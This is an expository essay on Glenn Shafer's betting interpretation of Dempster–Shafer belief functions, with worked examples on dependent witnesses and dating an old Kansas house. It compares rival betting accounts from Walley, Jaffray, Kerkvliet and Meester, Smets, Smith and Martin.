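De Moivre's method of spending the winnings from one ticket on another gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 that Bill and Tom are both precise, provided that 0.7 is still a good price for a ticket on Tom's precision after you learn whether Bill is precise. The judgement of irrelevance is therefore that learning whether either witness is precise would not help anyone beat the probabilities for the other.

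Shafer's betting interpretation turns the requirement that bodies of evidence be "entirely distinct" into a definite claim that critics can dispute. Seidenfeld's two instruments, for example, do not meet the requirement if their errors are correlated, because someone who has observed past pairs of errors can use one instrument's error to bet on the other's.

Dempster's rule applies independent combination, conditioning and transfer of belief in turn. It requires the judgement that what the witnesses said would not help anyone beat the probabilities for their reliability, except by ruling out some combinations of reliable and unreliable witnesses. In 2008 Shafer called the rule unnecessary, since you can always carry out the steps separately. He kept it as a unifying idea because each step is also a special case of the rule. For example, conditioning on A is the same as combining your evidence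 with a belief function that gives A a belief of 1.

Betty's and Sally's errors can't be treated as independent if the same thing could have fooled them both. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dog was in the house and made a noise that either of them would have taken for a burglar, and each also has a separate 5% chance of being mistaken for some other reason. Each witness is then reliable about 90% of the time, and treating their errors as independent gives a belief of 0.99 in the burglar. But if you learn that Betty was wrong, a dog becomes a likely explanation, and the probability that Sally was wrong too rises from about 0.1 to about 0.54. Anyone who knows about Betty's mistake can then expect a large profit from buying tickets that pay if Sally was wrong, as long as they still sell at the old price.

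Shafer's remedy is to treat the dog as a separate question. The witnesses then establish that there was a burglar if there was no dog and at least one of them made no other error, which has probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.05²), or about 0.948. In 1984, Shafer submitted a paper on re-sorting dependent evidence in this way to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which rejected it.

### The house in Kansas

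Shafer's old house is a more realistic test because the evidence includes no witness with a known record of reliability. The question was which section of the house was built first, the one with the concrete floor or the one with the oak floor. In 2016 Shafer returned to the five items of evidence from 1978 and presented a Bayesian analysis alongside the original one.

| Evidence | What it supports | Belief-function score | Bayesian likelihood ratio |
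|---|---|---|---|
| Builders seldom waste an outside wall | The partition between the sections was once the outside wall | 0.80 | none (used for the prior) |
| No visible crack beneath the partition | The partition rests on the concrete floor | 0.98 | 100 |
| Slight footing under the oak floor | The oak floor never supported an outside wall | 0.50 | 2 |
| Stubs in the attic | A roof once covered only the concrete section | 0.80 | 100 |
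| The neighbour's recollection | The concrete section came first | 0.08 | 1.5 |

The scores reflect how far Shafer trusted his evidence and reasoning, not frequencies. In 1978 he guessed that builders replace the outside wall in far fewer than 20% of enlargements, but he gave a score of only 0.80 because his understanding of building was imperfect. He got the neighbour's 0.08 by multiplying 0.2 for the old man's memory by 0.4 for his own reasoning from it.

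Either the stubs or the neighbour's recollection would be enough to show that the concrete section came first. The fact that the partition rests on the concrete floor would also be enough if the partition was the original outside wall or if the oak floor never supported an outside wall. (Shafer had ruled out that someone jacked up an outside wall and poured a floor beneath it.) The probability that this third argument holds is 0.98 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.882. All three arguments fail with probability 0.20 × 0.92 × 0.118, or about 0.022, so the degree of belief that the concrete section came first is about 0.98.

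In 1978 Shafer called the independence of the five items "merely a judgment". By 2016 he could describe it as the judgement that no item provides information that would help anyone beat the probabilities underlying the others. The 1978 paper had already suggested how this judgement might fail. Another person might suspect that Shafer's views of the footing and the stubs both came from some basic misunderstanding about houses, in which case the two items would share a source of error. The conclusion can survive much of this suspicion, since removing both items lowers the belief only to 0.80.

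For the Bayesian analysis, Shafer gave prior probabilities to seven possible histories of the house and multiplied them by the likelihood ratios in the table. This also requires judging that the new items are independent of one another given each history. The final probabilities of the four histories in which the concrete section came first add up to 0.9998, but the 2016 slides mistakenly give the total as 0.98, the same as the belief that it did.

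The difference comes mainly from the strength Shafer gave the individual items. Combining a score of 0.80 with a prior probability distribution by Dempster's rule has the same effect as applying a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5. For the stubs, Shafer's Bayesian ratio was 100. Both analyses strongly favour the concrete section, but the numbers do not show that the two methods agree as closely as the slides suggest.

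In 1978 Shafer considered explaining the example's score of 0.98 by saying that 98% of "such perceptions" must be right, but he dismissed this as a strained metaphor because no real class of such perceptions exists. In 2016 he still used the scores by comparing the evidence with canonical examples, and he claimed only that nobody will beat the probabilities in those examples when they belong to a sequence of similar forecasts. You can't test 0.98 by betting repeatedly on one partition in Kansas, so you can only ask whether the evidence is as strong as a forecast of 0.98 in a game where such a test is possible.

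### What people continue to believe

Shafer writes in his memoir that people continue to believe the old probabilities "cannot be beat". Game-theoretic probability thus gives the theory of evidence the meaning it lacked.

This meaning conflicts with Shafer's aim in the 1970s, which was to give degrees of belief a mathematics independent of probability. If a degree of belief always comes from probabilities that you continue to believe, you can do all the combining with those probabilities and transfer the result at the end. The psychologist David Krantz told Shafer that the canonical examples had brought him back close to Dempster's starting point, and Shafer came to agree.

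Fisher's argument about errors of measurement fits the same pattern. Shafer describes it as a forecasting game in which you know Forecaster's probabilities but can't see Reality's moves directly. Suppose a thermometer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a degree, and it reads 38°C. Before the reading, the probability that the error would be less than one degree was about 0.95. If you continue to believe that probability after the reading, you have a belief of about 0.95 that the patient's temperature is between 37 and 39°C. But if the thermometer reads 45°C and the patient is sitting up and chatting, you should not continue to believe it, because the error must be much larger than one degree.

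Dempster–Shafer theory in turn gives game-theoretic probability a way to combine contradictory reports. In an April 2010 talk in Brest, also titled *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief*, Shafer began with a statistician who aims to be right 95% of the time. Two statisticians can both achieve this and still tell a court contradictory things. Forecasters who pass Ville's tests can contradict each other in the same way, since each has done well only on a particular sequence of forecasts. The court needs a way to weigh the two reports together, and Dempster's rule provides one if the court can make the necessary judgements of irrelevance.

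Shafer claims only that the betting interpretation vindicates Dempster–Shafer theory "in some degree", and he concedes that these judgements are often unreasonable. For example, two expert witnesses who learned the same faulty method from one textbook would be no more independent than Betty and Sally listening to the dog.

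## How the paper was received, and the rival betting accounts

Shafer presented the betting interpretation in Brest in April 2010, at the founding meeting of the Belief Functions and Applications Society, which Dempster also attended. On one slide of *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief*, Shafer wrote that "Only Ville can justify Dempster's rule of combination." He repeated this claim in his 2016 memoir, which he wrote at the invitation of Thierry Denoeux, the editor of the journal that had printed the paper.

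Few other people seem to have used the idea or argued against it in print. The computer scientist Fabio Cuzzolin described it in *Reasoning with random sets* (2024), a research agenda for the field. He called the paper "interesting, although rather overlooked" and accurately summarised its two ways of betting, but he credited it to "Dubucs and Shafer" when Shafer wrote it alone. He didn't adopt the betting interpretation, preferring to treat a belief function as a random variable whose observed values are sets. He thinks the interpretation of the theory still needs to be settled.

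Several later writers on closely related questions don't mention the paper, though this isn't evidence that they reject it. In *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2018), the mathematicians Kerkvliet and Meester wrote that mainstream probability had ignored belief functions partly because belief functions lacked a behavioural interpretation, meaning one that derives degrees of belief from the bets a person will accept. They cite the 1981 essay in which Shafer denied the need for such an interpretation, but not his later paper. A plausible reason is that Shafer's later reading doesn't require anyone to accept a bet.

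The main rival accounts start from bets that people accept. They differ in whether they single out belief functions from other ways of setting prices and whether they give any reason to use Dempster's rule.

### Coherent buyers

The statistician Peter Walley developed the most general of these accounts in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A gamble is any uncertain payoff, and its lower prevision is the highest price you would pay for it. This extends the one-sided reading that Williams had considered from tickets to all gambles. When there are finitely many outcomes, your prices are coherent if they meet three conditions:

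- You will pay at least the smallest amount the gamble can return.
- If someone multiplies all the payoffs by a positive number, you multiply your price by the same number.
- You will pay at least as much for two gambles together as for the two separately.

Kerkvliet and Meester derive these conditions from rules about which bets you accept. They admit that the rules describe highly idealised people, since anyone willing to risk one euro on an event must also be willing to risk a million on the same terms.

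Nobody can combine a coherent buyer's offers into a sure loss for the buyer. But coherent prices need not form a belief function. For example, suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 4. You know that it either picks 1 or 2 with equal probability or picks each of the four numbers with equal probability, but you don't know which. A cautious buyer calculates a gamble's expected payoff in each case and pays the smaller amount. Kerkvliet and Meester use these prices in their example, but they give only the formula, and the machine is added here as an illustration.

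The table compares two pairs of tickets. For each pair, it shows the sum of the payoffs that the tickets guarantee individually, given different things you might learn about the number.

| What you know about the number | Tickets on {2, 3, 4} and {2} | Tickets on {2, 3} and {2, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| It is 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It is 3, or it is 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| It is 4, or it is 2 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| It is 3 or 4, or it is 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 |
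| It may be 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Price the cautious buyer pays** | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |

The first pair never guarantees less than the second and sometimes guarantees more, yet the buyer pays less for it. Kerkvliet and Meester call a bettor B-consistent if this never happens, so that whenever one list of gambles guarantees at least as much as another in every state of knowledge, the bettor's total price for it is at least as high. They prove that Bel is a belief function exactly when it gives the prices that some coherent and B-consistent bettor would pay for tickets.

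A ticket on A and a ticket on not-A together guarantee 1 even if you know nothing, but neither guarantees anything alone. An ignorant buyer can therefore offer nothing for either ticket, but only if the guarantees are added up separately. If you compare lists of tickets by what they guarantee as a whole, the same kind of argument leads to ordinary probabilities.

It is less clear why a sensible buyer must be B-consistent. The buyer in the example knows something definite about the machine and can't be forced into a loss. Kerkvliet and Meester concede that beyond avoiding guaranteed losses "things are, of course, debatable". They reply that it is rational to pay more when the total guaranteed revenue goes up, and that belief functions are easier to work with than coherent prices in general. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows what this buyer has done wrong.

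### Tickets that pay only on proof

Jean-Yves Jaffray, a decision theorist in Paris, instead changed the conditions under which a ticket pays. In an ordinary bet, the players eventually find out which outcome occurred. Jaffray considered bets under partially resolved uncertainty, where the players may learn only that the truth lies in some set e. A ticket on A pays 1 if e guarantees A, and otherwise pays nothing. If nobody finds out whether a limb fell on your car, the ticket on "a limb fell" and the ticket on "no limb fell" both pay nothing.

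Jaffray's bookmaker quotes a single price for each ticket, and a gambler can take either side. Jaffray showed that the bookmaker avoids a sure loss exactly when the prices form a belief function. The proof follows de Finetti's. Prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are averages of the possible payoffs, with the same non-negative weights for every ticket. The possible results here are the sets e. If e has weight m(e) and the weights add up to 1, the average payoff of a ticket on A is

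Σ m(e), summed over every e contained in A,

which is Bel(A). So a price of 0.9 for "a limb fell" amounts to a probability of 0.9 that you will be able to prove it.

The guaranteed payoffs in the table above are the payoffs of Jaffray's tickets. Kerkvliet and Meester, who don't cite him, let tickets pay according to the truth but require buyers to compare them as though they paid only on proof. Jaffray doesn't need this requirement because his tickets do pay only on proof. The drawback is that his version interprets belief in A as a price for a bet on proof of A, and most people who bet that a limb fell want to be paid if it fell, even without proof. *Coherence in the aggregate* (2015) continues in this direction, proposing a betting method for belief functions on events that can be true to a degree.

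### Converting beliefs before betting

Philippe Smets, who led much of the European work on belief functions, developed the transferable belief model with Robert Kennes. In this model, you hold and combine your beliefs as belief functions, and convert them into ordinary probabilities only when you have to bet. The conversion divides the belief committed to each set equally among its members. After Betty's report, 0.9 of your belief is committed to "a limb fell" and 0.1 is open. The limb gets the 0.9 plus half of the open 0.1, so you would buy or sell a ticket on it at 0.95.

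You can't recover the beliefs from these bets, because someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it will both bet on heads at 0.5. The price also depends on how you list the possibilities. If you split "no limb fell" into "a limb is hanging loose" and "all the limbs are sound", the open 0.1 is divided three ways and the price of a ticket that pays if a limb fell drops to about 0.93, although Betty has told you nothing new. Even if you settle on a list before betting, as Smets could reply you should, the prices still reflect the list as well as the evidence, and they give no reason to start from belief functions.

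### What the rivals do with Dempster's rule

None of these betting arguments gets as far as Dempster's rule on its own.

| Account | Does the betting argument single out belief functions? | Does it justify Dempster's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Walley | No, other prices are coherent too | No, it leads to a different rule for learning |
| Jaffray | Yes | No, it concerns one set of prices at one time |
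| Kerkvliet and Meester | Yes | No, they develop the theory without it |
| Smets | No, bets follow ordinary probabilities | No, he defended combination by separate axioms |
| Shafer | No, other prices can be just as hard to beat | Yes, if the judgements of irrelevance hold |

Shafer's "no" in the second column matters because Ville's principle allows prices that don't form a belief function. The cautious buyer's prices for the machine are an example. They are never higher than the true probabilities, so nobody will get rich by selling tickets to that buyer. Shafer gets the belief function from the multivalued mapping, then uses the betting argument to explain what its numbers mean.

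The accounts differ even on the simplest use of Dempster's rule, which is updating beliefs after learning for certain that B is true. In the earlier example that divided belief equally between A and B, Dempster's rule gives A a belief of 1/2 after you learn B. Walley's conditional price for A is 0, because A and B might never happen together.

With Jaffray's tickets, the answer depends on the terms of the refund. If you get your money back unless someone proves B, the ticket on A is worth 0. If you get it back only when someone disproves B, and the ticket pays whenever the evidence together with B would prove A, it is worth 1/2. So Jaffray's bets can reproduce Dempster's answer, but using that price after you learn B again requires a judgement of irrelevance, namely that B gives no further information about what the evidence would have been. Jaffray's condition for avoiding a sure loss doesn't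 supply that judgement.

Kerkvliet and Meester (2018) reject Dempster's rule outright in a companion paper, *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*. They think the rule confuses independent evidence with independent phenomena, and they keep only the idea of independent phenomena. But when you learn for certain that something is true, their method gives the same result as Dempster's rule. Their disagreement with Shafer is therefore about combining two uncertain reports. In their paper on betting, they leave conditional beliefs for later work and expect the right method to depend on the situation.

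Critics of Dempster's rule also have a simple example in which following it can lose money. In the three prisoners problem, Art may have no idea how the guard chooses between Bob and Carl when both will go free. Dempster's rule then raises Art's belief that he will be executed from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. An opponent can buy a ticket on Art's execution from him at 1/3 before the guard speaks and sell it back to him at 1/2 afterwards, for a certain profit of 1/6.

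The statisticians Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng discussed sure losses of this kind in *Statistical Science*, and the journal published several responses. Wheeler, in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, replied that lower previsions avoid this problem because the theory starts from coherence and the avoidance of sure loss. Dilation can still occur, in which learning something makes your probabilities less precise, whatever you learn. Liu and Martin (2021), in *Comment*, offered their own statistical method, which they say gives reliable inferences without exposing its users to sure loss.

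Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, used the history of updating to explain its limits, and Gong and Meng (2021), in *Rejoinder*, responded to his contribution first. On the Ville reading, Art's mistake is to treat the guard's choice of name as irrelevant, so the sure loss counts against that judgement. This won't satisfy critics who want a rule that protects them automatically, since Art can apply Dempster's rule without noticing the mistake.

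### Belief without betting

The philosopher Nicholas Smith thinks belief functions need no bets to give them meaning. In *Respecting evidence* (Smith 2022), the number attached to a claim directly measures how strongly you believe it, from 0 for no support to 1 for complete support. He also argues that belief functions are simpler than sets of probabilities, since you just divide one unit of belief among whichever nonempty sets of possibilities you choose. He quotes Walley's own remark that it is "misleading and unnecessary" to regard a belief function as a bound on some unknown probability.

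Smith uses Dempster's rule to handle a case that troubles defenders of sets of probabilities. A test tube contains chemical X or chemical Y, and you have no evidence about which. A test that is right 90% of the time reports X. If you start with the set of all possible probabilities for X, the result leaves that set unchanged, so you learn nothing from the test. With a belief function, your belief in X rises from 0 to 0.9, which Smith considers obviously correct.

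On the Ville reading, 0.9 is a claim that could turn out to be wrong. If X is as rare in the laboratory as falling limbs were in Betty's case, a bettor who knows this will easily beat 0.9. You may still be entitled to 0.9 as long as neither you nor anyone betting with you has such information. Smith's direct reading doesn't include this condition, and he explains Dempster's rule by assuming that the bodies of evidence are distinct, without saying how to tell whether they are.

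The statistician Ryan Martin asks how often degrees of belief mislead. Martin (2025), in *Reliable statistical inference using consonant belief functions*, a lecture to a school run by the Belief Functions and Applications Society, starts from a problem he calls false confidence. However you turn data into probabilities for an unknown quantity, some false hypotheses will often get a high probability.

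For example, suppose you use the thermometer with a standard error of half a degree on a patient whose temperature is exactly 38°C. After each reading, you follow Fisher and treat the temperature as normally distributed around that reading. The hypothesis "the temperature differs from 38°C by more than a hundredth of a degree" is false, but you will give it a probability of at least 0.98 whatever the reading, because the interval within a hundredth of a degree of 38°C is too narrow to get more than 0.02.

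Martin's remedy gives each possible value a plausibility, which is the probability of getting data that fit the value no better than the actual data do, if that value were the true one. For a reading of 38°C, the plausibility of 39°C is the probability of an error of at least one degree in either direction, or about 0.05. Belief in a hypothesis is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any value that contradicts it. Whatever the true value is, its plausibility is α or less in at most a proportion α of cases. So at most 5% of readings would give you a belief above 0.95 in the false hypothesis about the thermometer.

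Martin also describes the problem as a bet against a "scrutinizer". If you trusted the normal distribution, you would be willing, after every reading, to sell for 0.02 a ticket that pays 1 if the temperature is within a hundredth of a degree of 38°C. If the temperature was 38°C, you would lose 0.98 each time. This is close to Shafer's idea of beating the probabilities, but Martin's standard is stricter because he wants protection for every possible temperature, including the one that suits the scrutinizer. Shafer requires only the judgement that nobody with the information at hand will beat the probabilities.

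Martin's standard favours consonant belief functions, in which the sets that receive belief are nested, over belief functions in general. He proves that any method meeting his standard has a consonant counterpart that also meets it and is at least as precise. Consonant belief functions often give a claim or its denial a belief of 0, which can look wasteful. He defends them by citing Shafer and Vovk on Cournot's principle, under which only very high and very low values are informative about the world.

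Martin doesn't use Dempster's rule either. If you have all the data, he argues, you should analyse them together, because requiring the answer to agree with a combination of separate analyses can only make it less efficient. He would consider a rule of combination if he had only the separate results and not the data behind them. A court hearing two experts is often in that position. For such cases he suggests rules that keep the sets nested, but he leaves open whether the combined beliefs would still meet his standard.
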